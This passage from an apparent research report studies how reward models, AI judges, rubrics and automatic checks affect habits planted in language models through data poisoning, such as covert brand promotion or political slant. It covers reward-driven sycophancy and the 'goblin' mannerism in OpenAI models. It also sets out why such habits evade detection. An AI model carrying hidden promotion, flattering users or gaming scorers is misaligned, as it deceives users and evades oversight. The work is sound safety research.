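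The AI judges' inconsistency is easier to interpret. Swapping the order of the two answers should reverse a judge's choice of first or second, but on average it failed to do so in 31% of cases. The judges also rated advertisements at the end much higher than people did. Claude Opus 4.6 gave that position an overall score of 0.69 without a label and 0.85 with one, compared with 0.28 and 0.36 from people. Six of the eight judges preferred the version with the more visible unlabeled advertisement in at most 13% of comparisons, while people preferred it in 30%. Replacing human raters with these judges would increase the pressure to make unlabeled promotion less conspicuous, but it would still not discourage the promotion itself.

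### How opposite preferences cancel out

Raters may have no preference about brand promotion because they don't care about the brand, but even when they care a great deal about political slant, their preferences can cancel out. For example, a poison might make a model speak warmly of one party in 20% of its answers about tax policy. If the party's supporters pick the warm answer 60% of the time and its opponents pick it 40% of the time, an evenly divided pool of raters will pick it in half of all comparisons. Preference training then gives no average push in either direction.

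This kind of indifference depends on who the raters are. If supporters made up 55% of the pool, the warm answer would win 51% of comparisons, and DPO at its optimum with β = 0.1 would raise the habit's rate from 20% to 27%. With 60% supporters, the rate would reach 36%. Changing the contractor that supplies the raters could therefore change what happens to a slant, even if no rater changed their mind. When raters simply don't care about printers, their indifference doesn't depend on the mix of supporters and opponents in this way.

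An even split among raters can also hide two opposite effects. When people rate answers to their own questions, their phrasing may reveal their political views. A reward model could then learn to score warm answers highly for supporters and critical answers highly for opponents. A model trained on those scores would keep the same average slant but become more partisan with each group. Measuring slant only on neutral questions would miss this.

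Raters can disagree because of taste as well as politics. *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (Turner-Smith, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people rated how likely they would be to click on advertisements in chatbot answers. The raters' agreement was only 0.29, where 1 means complete agreement.

### User approval as a reward

Users' ratings are an especially poor defense against model habits that people like without noticing. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The company partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users can often tell when they are being flattered, but those who enjoy it have little reason to press thumbs-down.

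A recommendation for Orvane would give users even less reason to object. They rate an answer soon after reading it, before they have bought the printer or compared it with another. If the printer later disappoints them, they may blame the manufacturer rather than the chatbot. In the experiments by Salvi and colleagues, people who used the chatbots reported more satisfaction than people who used search, including when the chatbot pushed sponsored books. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of promotion from the appeal of conversation, but it shows that people can be satisfied with an assistant that is steering them.

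### Instructions that could penalize a brand preference

Whether raters oppose a habit also depends on the questions they answer. Tang and colleagues asked raters about credibility, helpfulness, convincingness, relevance and neutrality. An informative answer that names Orvane could do well on the first four. The paper reports that the unlabeled GPT-4o advertisements scored highest on those four, but it doesn't report this for neutrality, which comes closest to the problem. Even when asked about neutrality, a rater who sees one reasonable recommendation can't tell whether the model would have recommended a rival just as readily.

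Annotators in LLMAdBench are asked more directly which version feels more trustworthy and less manipulative, including whether the advertisement is suitable, transparent and "not overly pushy". If they compared an answer containing an undisclosed advertisement with one containing none, they might well favor the second, but only if they knew the first contained an advertisement. In a poisoned model, nobody has paid for the recommendation or marked it as an advertisement, so annotators could reasonably conclude that the question doesn't apply.

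A developer could avoid this difficulty by telling raters to mark down every answer that recommends a single brand. In the earlier example, Orvane appears in 20% of printer answers, another brand in 40% and no brand in 40%. If the instruction lowered the reward by 0.1 for every answer that names a brand, training to the optimum at β = 0.1 would reduce Orvane to 12% and the other brands to 24%. Orvane would still account for a third of all recommendations, and many people who asked for a specific recommendation would no longer get one.

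Asking raters to prefer answers that compare several products would harm users less. It would discourage answers that mention only Orvane, but the model could satisfy the instruction by listing three printers and always putting Orvane first. To penalize that pattern, raters would need to know how often Orvane comes first across many answers, and they can't learn that from any instruction about judging a single pair.

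## What reward models, AI judges and automatic checks score

Reinforcement learning produces far more responses than people could read, so an automatic scorer usually replaces human raters. It may be a reward model, a general language model acting as a judge, a written rubric or a check on the final answer. Like a human rater, each normally receives only one response or a few at a time, so it can't measure how often a model names Orvane. A scorer could still discourage the habit by giving every answer that names Orvane a slightly lower score.

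### Style in learned reward models

Preference judgments record which response won but not why, so any feature that often accompanies winning responses can raise a reward model's score. Most measurements of this effect concern style.

The benchmark RM-Bench pairs a better answer with a worse one and varies their formatting. The better answer has the richer style on easy questions and the plainer style on hard ones. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) tested three reward models on RM-Bench in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. The models picked the better answer 87–93% of the time on easy questions but only 46–52% on hard ones, where guessing would score 50%. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, did only slightly better than one with 2 billion. In one of the paper's examples, a long answer with bold text and a made-up "autumn hormone" that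 turns leaves red scored slightly higher than a short, correct answer.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, found similar results for five other reward models, which averaged 52.5% on the hard questions. They also built a test of style conflicts from human votes on chatbot answers. The reward models agreed with the human choice on this test only 33% of the time on average.

*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covered more features with a benchmark called JudgeBiasBench, built from pairs of answers that people had ranked. A language model rewrote both answers, taking a feature such as confident wording out of the better one and adding it to the worse one. A second model then checked that the better answer was still better. The table shows how often scorers that had ranked the original pair correctly got the rewritten pair wrong. The AI judges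 are Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Kimi K2, all from 2025.

| Feature added to the worse answer | Seven reward models | Four AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 12.5–38.2% | 11.2–30.5% |
| Attractive formatting | 20.4–50.2% | 12.2–22.1% |
| Specific details | 7.8–38.2% | 1.4–10.0% |
| Assertiveness | 6.3–28.1% | 5.9–11.6% |
| Agreement or flattery | 10.5–20.5% | 8.1–14.8% |
| Positive emotion | 4.7–14.9% | 3.0–8.3% |

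Some of these reversals are noise. For one of the two most robust reward models, the rewriting made 288 correct rankings wrong and 243 wrong rankings correct. Accuracy fell only from 83.0% to 81.5%, which could be chance. For most of the other scorers, clearly more rankings went from correct to wrong than from wrong to correct.

A preference too weak to change many rankings can still matter in training. In the same robust model, the better answer's average lead shrank by 0.61 points, from 9.15 to 8.54. That hardly matters when one answer is much better than the other. But between two otherwise equal answers, a 0.61-point lead on the Bradley–Terry scale would correspond to a 65% chance of being preferred, more than enough to make a habit dominant at β = 0.1. The comparison is rough because the figure averages over nine kinds of edit and because rewriting may have made the answers more alike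 in quality.

A reward model's general accuracy also poorly predicts how it treats such features. Two of the models that Zhou and colleagues tested ranked the original pairs correctly 83% of the time, but after the rewriting, one reversed its correct rankings twice as often as the other.

None of these features is promotion, though one test comes close to measuring how reward models treat an irrelevant insertion. Zhou and colleagues added a statement such as "I am a woman" to the start of the better answer only. This flipped the reward models' preference to the worse answer in 15–35% of cases for gender and 18–55% for race. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as social bias, but they did not test a neutral insertion of the same length, so it could also be a penalty for an out-of-place sentence. If so, reward models would probably mark down an advertisement in a cover letter, but not a recommendation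 for Orvane in an answer about printers.

### Where reward models and people differ

A scorer's preference for a feature is a problem mainly when people don't share it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) had people, reward models and AI judges evaluate the same rewritten answers. For each of five features, the researchers made 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that feature, and three people judged each pair. All four reward models were trained on the same public collection of preference data.

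People and reward models largely agreed about lists, which both preferred to plain prose. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs testing jargon and more than half of those testing vagueness, where one answer made many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. The reward models chose the jargon-heavy and vague answers much more often than people did.

The jargon result suggests how a reward model can acquire a preference that raters never had. In a sample of the preference data, when only one response contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. When Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated jargon from other differences, people favored it less than the choices in that sample did. The responses with jargon may therefore have won for other reasons, and the reward models may have learned to reward the jargon itself. This happened with the word "AI" in *Alignment Tampering*, but there the researchers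 had created the link between the word and better answers, whereas the jargon data were ordinary. A 54.4% win rate is enough to matter, since DPO at its optimum with β = 0.1 would raise a habit's rate from 20% to 59%.

Evidence is mixed on whether reward models favor specific advice, the quality most likely to help Orvane. In JudgeBiasBench, reward models often scored the worse answer higher when it had more figures and technical terms, which suggests that a recommendation with a model number and running costs would score well. But the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested scored broad coverage above a few detailed claims, so they might rank a shallow survey of six printers above a detailed case for one. The habit would then score lower even if the reward model didn't penalize promotion itself.

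Training can pass these preferences to a model quickly. Liu and colleagues trained two small models with GRPO on one reward model's scores. The average answer grew from 274 to 331 words in Qwen3-4B and from 301 to 318 in Llama-3.2-3B. In Claude Sonnet 5's assessment, verbosity and flattery rose in both models, while quality rose by less than 0.2 on a ten-point scale. Answers stayed close to their original length when the models were trained with an edited reward model that gave less weight to such features, so the growth came mostly from the original reward model.

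### AI judges

An AI judge can follow a written standard and often explains its choice before giving it. The four judges in the table above were usually less sensitive than the reward models to style, especially to irrelevant detail. Smaller models, including several that researchers had trained as judges, did much worse at judging.

Flattery is an exception to this advantage. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked questions that contained an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. Three AI judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, whereas people preferred it about half the time. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did. Replacing human raters with these judges could therefore make flattery nearly universal, because at β = 0.1 a habit that wins 75% of mixed pairs would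 spread to nearly every answer.

The human result is a rare measurement of a visible habit that raters neither rewarded nor punished on average. Like most measurements of indifference, it is too imprecise to predict what training would do. With 100 pairs, the true rate at which raters prefer the response with the habit could easily be 45% or 55%. If the habit starts out in 20% of responses, DPO at its optimum with β = 0.1 would reduce that to 3% if the true rate is 45%, or raise it to 65% if the true rate is 55%.

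AI judges can also penalize habits that people accept. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites earlier work by Lee and colleagues in which AI judges marked down expressions of uncertainty, although people did not. Training with such a judge would therefore weaken a poison that made a model hedge its claims, but the poison might survive training with human raters. The AI judge would favor a poison that made the model sound confident.

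LLMAdBench doesn't show whether AI judges oppose promotion, since both answers in every pair contained the advertisement.

### Brands

Language models favor some brands over others, which could affect how they score answers that name a brand. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend one of ten skincare products, one from a real, well-known brand and nine with invented names. When the price, rating, reviews and ingredients were identical, the models chose the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

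The preference for real brands almost disappeared when the products differed. When an invented brand had clearly better specifications, the models chose the real one only 2–5% of the time. A lead of less than a tenth of a star in customer ratings was enough for the models to choose an invented brand in half of direct comparisons, although Claude was harder to sway than the other two. Results for USB cables and batteries were similar.

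In these experiments, brand worked as a tiebreaker. It therefore matters little to a shopper comparing unequal products, but it could decide what happens to a habit that raters would otherwise ignore. Suppose one comparison in ten between printer answers is a true tie, and an AI judge settles all the ties in favor of the famous brand and splits the rest evenly. The famous brand then wins 55% of comparisons with Orvane. By the same calculation as for flattery, a planted preference for the famous brand would rise from 20% to 65% and a planted preference for Orvane would fall to 3%, even though the judge detected neither poison.

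Chu and Hou's models were choosing products, however, whereas a judge compares whole answers, and the wording of those answers could easily outweigh the brand. In a second experiment, they kept the products identical but added marketing text to the description of one invented brand. Claims that looked like evidence, such as an invented clinical trial, raised that brand's share of wins from about 4% to 73%. Urgency, discounts from a higher price and similar sales tactics raised it only to 10–13%. An AI judge might therefore favor planted text about Orvane that cites test results, but probably not a pushy advertisement.

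Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance*, tested brand preference in an actual judging task. GPT-4o rated how well 2,000 retail advertisements matched search queries, with only the retailer's name changed. It rated the advertisements "bad" 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points less often when they carried a large, well-known retailer's name than when they carried the names of five other retailers. For job advertisements, it rated the better-known of two platforms "bad" or "fair" instead of "good" 4.9 points less often. The researchers anonymized the retailers and shifted the published rates by undisclosed amounts, so only the differences are meaningful.

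Fame did not explain the whole pattern. GPT-4o gave another retailer, Retailer B, its second-lowest rate of "bad" ratings, while a smaller model trained for the task scored Retailer B's advertisements lowest of the six. Training could therefore push a model toward or away from a brand depending on the scorer. When Wang and colleagues removed half of the well-known retailer's favorable examples from the smaller model's training data, that retailer lost some of its advantage. Removing a random half of all the retailer's examples did not have this effect. This suggests that a scorer can learn a brand preference from how often a name appears with good ratings.

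These results fit Parikh's suspicion that models pick up the brand preferences of their judges.

### Political slant

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay et al., 2024) found that open reward models tended to score left-leaning statements above right-leaning ones, and that larger models did so more strongly. A reward model with that lean would penalize a poison that made a model speak warmly of a right-wing party and reward one that made it speak warmly of a left-wing party. Current reward models learn from different data, so this result is only weak evidence about them.

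The positive emotion test in JudgeBiasBench found that a cheerful tone seldom made a wrong answer win. That result doesn't fill this gap, because a model can praise a party in dry language, and a scorer's ratings might be unaffected by cheerfulness but strongly favor one side of an argument.

### Written rubrics

A rubric replaces a single overall judgment with a list of separate criteria. An AI grader gives the response y a score s on each item, and the reward is the weighted sum

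R(y) = w₁s₁(y) + w₂s₂(y) + … + w_K s_K(y)

The reward gap for a habit is therefore the weighted sum of the score differences on each rubric item. If no item mentions the habit, the gap's direct part is zero and only the bundled part remains. Suppose a rubric scores printer advice from 0 to 1 on accuracy, clarity and specificity, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If Orvane answers score 0.5 higher on specificity and the same on everything else, they gain 0.10 in reward. At β = 0.1, that doubles the habit's rate from 20% to 40%, even though the word "brand" isn't in the rubric.

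In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models into a 329-item rubric covering matters such as overstated certainty and harsh feedback. They used 89 of the items to score answers from three models (Gemma 3, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS). Each model also ranked the answers under guidance from the constitution, and the researchers weighted the items to best predict those rankings.

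The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the weight for sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen3 and negative for GPT-OSS. Because the fit accounts for the other 88 items, a positive weight looks like a direct preference for flattery, although it could also reflect some quality that the items missed. Either way, the written instruction did not ensure that the reward opposed sycophancy. The rubric did make the problem visible as a positive weight, and penalizing that item reduced sycophancy in all three models.

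The researchers also changed the weights on liberal and conservative argument, then fine-tuned the models on the highest-scoring answer to each of a set of political questions. The models' political lean moved in the chosen direction, even on topics left out of the training. A rubric can thus oppose or strengthen a planted slant on tax policy even if none of the training questions are about taxes. Raising the weight on helpfulness also made some models' answers more liberal, so changing the weight on one rubric item can shift a slant that the item doesn't mention.

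Gaebler and colleagues warn that any behavior missing from the rubric can't be directly controlled and may become a way to get higher scores. But an omission can also protect a model from bad labels. In another experiment, they altered preference labels to favor job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the models trained with them. The rubric had an item for treating people differently by gender, but none for which gender should get which job, and models trained with it changed little. A rubric with no items about brands would similarly make it hard for slanted labels to teach a preference for Orvane, though it couldn't directly remove a preference the model already had.

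Adding an item about brand favoritism might not be enough, because neither a grader nor a human rater can detect favoritism from one reasonable recommendation. Gaebler and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with sycophancy, because agreement with a user may be sincere. Their grader compared the original response with new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. That works because sycophancy depends on the user's opinion. The Orvane habit doesn't depend on anything the user says about Orvane, so it would appear just as often in the new responses.

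### Automatic checks

If an automatic check gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward gap for a habit is the difference in accuracy between responses that show the habit and responses that don't. A model could end every solution with a compliment to Orvane's calculators and lose no reward, as long as the compliment didn't affect the mathematics.

If solutions with the compliment were correct 0.2 percentage points less often, training to the optimum would cut the habit from 20% to 3% at β = 0.001 but leave it almost unchanged at β = 0.1.

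A check can also penalize a commercial preference by accident. Suppose a poison makes a model favor one company's software library when it writes code. The preference doesn't lower the score if the test environment includes the library and the code works. But if the library is missing, every program that uses it fails, and training will quickly discourage the preference, at least on similar tasks.

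Style can change under automatic checks that don't score it. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning with automatic rewards for correct answers and for a required format. Its reasoning began to mix languages and became hard to read. For the next model, DeepSeek added a separate reward for staying in one language, which slightly lowered performance. Mixing languages may therefore have helped the model reach correct answers, in which case the answer check slightly favored it. The drift could also have come partly from the instability that arises when several styles earn the same reward.

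In earlier experiments, the planted behaviors that survived automatic checks, such as the command-line agent's, depended on triggers, so those experiments don't show whether a visible habit would survive. Mathematics and coding tasks would also rarely expose the Orvane habit, because few of them involve printers.

### How the scorers compare

In the table, "indifferent" refers only to the direct part of the reward gap, so differences in quality bundled with the habit can still strengthen or weaken it. "Unmeasured" means none of the studies above tested the behavior directly.

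| Scorer | Brand promotion | Sentiment slant | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward models | Unmeasured | Favors a cheerful tone slightly; open models in 2024 favored left-leaning statements | Favors length and formatting, and often confidence and jargon |
| AI judges | Unmeasured for promotion as such; may favor famous brands and penalize unknown ones in close comparisons | Favors flattery of the user; unmeasured for warmth toward a party | Favors length and formatting, but usually less than reward models do; penalizes expressions of uncertainty |
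| Written rubrics | Indifferent unless an item covers it and the grader can recognize it | Favors or penalizes a slant according to the weights; indifferent if no item covers it | Favors or penalizes what the items name; otherwise indifferent |
| Automatic checks | Indifferent unless it affects correctness | Indifferent unless it affects correctness | Indifferent unless it affects correctness or a required format |

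## How a rewarded mannerism spread through OpenAI's models

From late 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in answers about unrelated topics. The habit was an accidental result of a reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage a playful style, not deliberate poisoning. The case still shows that a habit that appears on ordinary prompts can pass through a frontier company's real training and into several commercial models. Most of what is known about it comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published on April 29, 2026.

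### The rise in creature words

The company first measured the habit in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked them to include the word. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't look alarming at the time.

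OpenAI gives no absolute rates, so the 175% rise could be from 1 answer in 10,000 to nearly 3. The models also used such words before GPT-5.1. A linguistics blogger, Ace Linguist (2026), found "gremlin" in a November 2024 chat with GPT-4o.

GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and users noticed. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) lists phrases they reported, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins." This time OpenAI found the mentions concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, a setting that told the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension". Nerdy made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per Nerdy response as per other response.

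Instructions to be playful would produce some mentions of goblins without special training, but two secondary accounts suggest that they don't explain a 78-fold difference. According to the blog post *Who Put Goblins into GPT-5.5?* (2026), use of "goblin" between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rose by 3,881.4% under the Nerdy personality and fell by 3.2% under the default one. The newsletter Learn AI Repeat's *ChatGPT goblins* repeats the Nerdy figure. If these figures are right, a Nerdy response from GPT-5.2 was only about twice as likely as others to mention goblins. This estimate also assumes that Nerdy's share of responses stayed the same and that the other personalities changed as the default did. If so, something in training must have caused the rest of the difference.

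### The reward that favored creatures

To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding tool, Codex, to compare responses the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

The smallest number of datasets that gives this percentage is 21, with 16 showing the tendency. A neutral reward would show it in 16 or more of 21 datasets in only about one in 75 audits. But OpenAI picked this reward from an unstated number, and the more rewards it checked, the more likely one was to stand out by chance. Chance is still a poor explanation, because the reward was linked to the Nerdy personality, which already produced most of the mentions.

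The audit compared the model's own responses, so it can't separate how much of the reward gap came from the goblins themselves and how much came from other traits of the answers that mentioned them. Those answers were probably more playful in general, which is what the reward was for, and they may also have explained things vividly. In a March 2026 discussion, *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, one commenter pointed out that engineers already say "gremlins in the machine" as shorthand for hidden complexity. OpenAI does not say whether people, a reward model or an AI grader produced the scores, and it gives no figure for the gap.

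The reward gap could have been small. If one stage of reward training at β = 0.1 had caused the entire 175% rise in "goblin", the formula for the optimum would give a reward gap of 0.10, equivalent to a scorer preferring the goblin answer 52.5% of the time. For "gremlin", the scorer's preference rate would be 51%.

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also shows that a small part of a reward can carry a trait. The researchers trained Llama models on scores from judges with different animal preferences. When they removed only the part of the reward on which the judges disagreed, a few percent of its variance, the preference no longer passed to the trained model. The effect was fragile, and in one case it held under one wording of the preference but disappeared under two others.

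Researchers outside AI companies have had less success tracing such habits. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) reports that Juzek and Ward found no evidence that architecture, the method of sampling words or the raw training data caused models to overuse "delve" and "intricate". Their results were consistent with a role for preference training, but they left the question open. OpenAI could go further because it had the rewards and the responses scored with them.

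### From the Nerdy prompt to other prompts

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. When it tracked the words during training, mentions without the prompt rose by nearly the same relative proportion as mentions with it, although the formula for reward training predicts no change without the prompt.

If goblin mentions rise by the same factor in Nerdy responses and in all others, most of them can still come from Nerdy responses. Suppose 3.9% of Nerdy responses and 0.05% of all others mention goblins, which matches the published finding that two-thirds of the mentions came from Nerdy responses. If training triples both rates, they become 11.7% and 0.15%, and Nerdy responses still account for two-thirds of the mentions.

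A simplified model in *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) suggests why the proportions might match. It treats a persona prompt as changing how often a language model uses each style. Reward training then raises or lowers each style's frequency by a factor that depends on the style and the problem, but not directly on the persona. If creature metaphors behave like a style, the same factor would apply with and without the Nerdy prompt. The analogy is loose because the rewards in the paper are for correct answers and don't depend on the persona.

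Words that fit almost any answer may also spread more easily. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a small artificial model could earn reward with strings that the checker wrongly accepted. A string that worked on every prompt was coherent, which roughly means that learning it on one prompt also taught it on others. Correct answers, which differed from prompt to prompt, had almost no coherence (0.03). "Goblin" can turn up in advice about ovens or in an explanation of a software bug, so rewards for it on many tasks could add up in the same way.

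The reported 3.2% fall under the default personality is hard to reconcile with this spread. However, OpenAI measured the spread in samples taken during training, while the blog's figures compare finished models. Other parts of training may have reduced the word's use in default answers. GPT-5.5 provides stronger evidence that the habit no longer needed the Nerdy prompt. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy responses from the comparison.

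### How recycled outputs compound a preference

Companies often use one model's outputs as training examples for the next. OpenAI describes a loop that begins when the reward favors a playful response that happens to contain a creature word. Reinforcement learning makes the model produce the word more often. Some of its responses then become SFT examples, and a model trained on them is more likely to use the word before any reward training begins. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data, it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

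An invented example shows how this compounds. Suppose people use a word in 1% of answers and a scorer prefers answers with it 51% of the time. At β = 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the word by about 1.5. SFT starts each new model at the rate in its examples, which may come from people, the previous model or both. The table shows the rate in each finished model.

| Model | All examples from people | Half from the previous model | All from the previous model |
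|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Second | 1.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Third | 1.5% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Fourth | 1.5% | 2.3% | 4.8% |
| Fifth | 1.5% | 2.4% | 6.9% |

With full recycling, the tenth model would use the word in 36% of its answers, even though the scorer's preference never changed. With half recycling, the rate levels off at about 2.8% because the human examples lower it each time. A rare habit keeps growing from model to model only if the recycled share of the examples, multiplied by the factor by which training raises the habit's odds, is greater than 1. Here that product is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. If the scorer preferred the word 52.5% of the time, the factor would be 2.7 and the product about 1.4, and the fifth model would use the word in 15% of its answers even with half recycling.

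Training a new model on an old model's outputs can also preserve a habit that training neither rewards nor penalizes. Suppose a company replaces the poisoned model, which names Orvane in 20% of its printer answers, with one whose pre-training data is clean. If all the new model's printer examples come from the old model, it too will name Orvane 20% of the time. If half come instead from human-written answers that name Orvane 5% of the time, the rate falls to 12.5%, and then to 8.75% in the next model trained on the same mix. The habit would thus outlive the poisoned data that caused it, but the human examples would gradually reduce it.

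Training may reinforce even material that contributes nothing to an answer. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes bursts of random tokens in another model's reasoning. The text after them mostly continued as if they weren't there. According to the report, the bursts were still likely to reinforce themselves, because they appeared in some reasoning that reached a rewarded answer. If so, a reward can strengthen a feature that it neither favors nor penalizes, at least for a while.

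### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. Since Nerdy produced two thirds of those mentions, moving its users to other settings would be enough to cause a large drop without any change to the model. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered out data containing creature words.

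These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy reward was still in use during that training, so the further increase in GPT-5.5 could have come from the SFT examples, the reward, or both.

Employees noticed GPT-5.5 mentioning goblins as soon as they began testing it in Codex. OpenAI responded with an instruction, which Willison (2026) quoted from the tool's published files, never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's question. An instruction leaves the learned habit in place, and OpenAI published a command for running Codex without the instruction. Arena, a site where people compare models, did not use the instruction, and it said in a post quoted in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* that it had confirmed the habit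 in its own traffic.

The same article shows how easily a small test can miss a habit like this. It describes about an hour spent trying to get GPT models to mention goblins by asking simple questions. When asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, GPT-5.5 didn't mention goblins in any of ten answers. The article concluded that the evidence counted against an origin in preference training, then added a link to OpenAI's explanation, which attributed the habit to a reward. Ten answers are too few to settle the matter, because a habit that appears in 1% of answers would be absent from all ten about 90% of the time.

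It is unclear whether newer models lost the habit, and there appears to be no public count of creature words for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6. eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* (2026) reported that OpenAI was cleaning the data for GPT-6, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention that model. *GPT-5.6 dialogue behavior* describes a user's informal test of a different mannerism, the model's tendency to seize on the user's wording. Telling the model to stop reduced this tendency but did not remove it.

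### A favored habit with a conspicuous word

The creature words support the prediction that a habit grows when a reward favors it, and they show that this can happen in a large company's models without anyone intending it. They don't test what happens when rewards are indifferent to a habit, because the Nerdy reward favored this one. The rest of the training evidently didn't cancel that reward's effect, but OpenAI hasn't said how its other rewards scored the words. Those rewards may have been neutral, or they may have penalized the words too weakly to make a difference.

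Bogdanovici, in *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, also points out that the account has no margins of error and doesn't separate the effects of the Nerdy prompt, the reward and the recycled examples. A decline in later models would not fill these gaps, because OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data at the same time. To learn whether the habit fades once nothing favors it, the company would have to train a copy of GPT-5.5 further without the Nerdy reward and track how often it uses creature words. The training would need fresh examples that use those words as often as the model already does.

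People noticed this habit because a goblin is out of place in an answer about ovens. They noticed a later change, which TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* reported in August 2026, for the same reason. Even so, about four months passed between OpenAI's first count of "goblin" and its retirement of the Nerdy personality. If a model had instead mentioned an Orvane printer in an answer about printers, users would have had nothing to complain about, and the safety researcher would have had no word to add to the list.

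## Finding and penalizing a habit that no one has noticed

If a planted habit survives because nothing in training opposes it, a developer can remove it by adding a penalty. But a developer would only penalize recommendations of the Orvane brand if they already suspected the habit. OpenAI could search its models' answers for "goblin" because users had complained. Users have no reason to complain about a modest brand preference, so the developer has to find it by measurement.

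### How many answers it takes

Suppose a clean model names a certain brand in 20% of its answers about printers and a poisoned model names it in 25%. A single answer is weak evidence of which model wrote it. If both models are equally likely at the start, an answer that names the brand raises the probability that the poisoned model wrote it to 56%, and an answer that leaves it out lowers the probability to 48%.

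Counting over many answers works better. The number needed from each model is roughly

n = (u + v)² · [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Setting u to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and setting v to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 20% and 25%, the formula gives about 1,090 answers from each model. The original Orvane poison, which raised the rate from 5% to 20%, would take only a little over 70. The answers should come from many different questions, since a thousand answers to one question measure the habit only on that question.

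A developer who doesn't know which brand to suspect has to test many, and about 5% of the unaffected brands would raise a false alarm. The usual correction divides that 5% by the number of tests, which raises the requirement from 1,090 answers to only about 2,600 for a hundred brands and 3,300 for a thousand. The same printer answers can be used to test every printer brand. Covering a hundred kinds of product with ten brands each would take about 670,000 answers from the two models together, which a large company could generate. But a poison might instead make a model favor a political party, a textbook or a turn of phrase, and nobody can list every possibility in advance.

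Finding a clean model for comparison may be harder than paying for the answers. The company's previous model may have learned from the same planted web pages, in which case both models would name the brand 25% of the time and the test would show no difference. A real difference wouldn't prove poisoning, because ordinary preference training also shifted brand preferences in Parikh's study. A large test would therefore find many differences that nobody planted.

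### Measuring the reward gap before training

A developer can also estimate whether the next training stage would strengthen a habit before running it. The simplest method is to take answers that recommend Orvane, replace the name with a rival's, and score both versions with the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues made the same kind of comparison for style with their rewritten answers. They recorded the difference in score for each pair and the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the rewritten version higher. The score difference is more useful for predicting the effect of training, because the shift in a habit's log-odds depends on how large that difference is.

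In *Alignment Tampering*, such a test would have given a clear warning. The reward model trained on the tampered comparisons gave matched replies an average score of 5.84 with the word "AI" and 5.23 without it. At β = 0.1, that gap of 0.61 would multiply the odds of the habit by about 450 at the optimum, and the habit did become universal in training.

However, a swap measures only the direct part of the gap, so a developer relying on swaps would have wrongly cleared the four outside reward models in that paper. To include the bundled part, the developer has to score unedited answers from the model that is about to be trained and compare those with and without the habit. This takes many more answers than swaps do, because the two versions in a swap are otherwise identical. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1, a thousand answers, 200 of them naming Orvane, would estimate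 the gap only to within about 0.15 either way. At β = 0.1, that margin is wide enough that a neutral-looking habit could fall to 5% or rise above 50%. Narrowing the margin to 0.02 would take about 60,000 answers.

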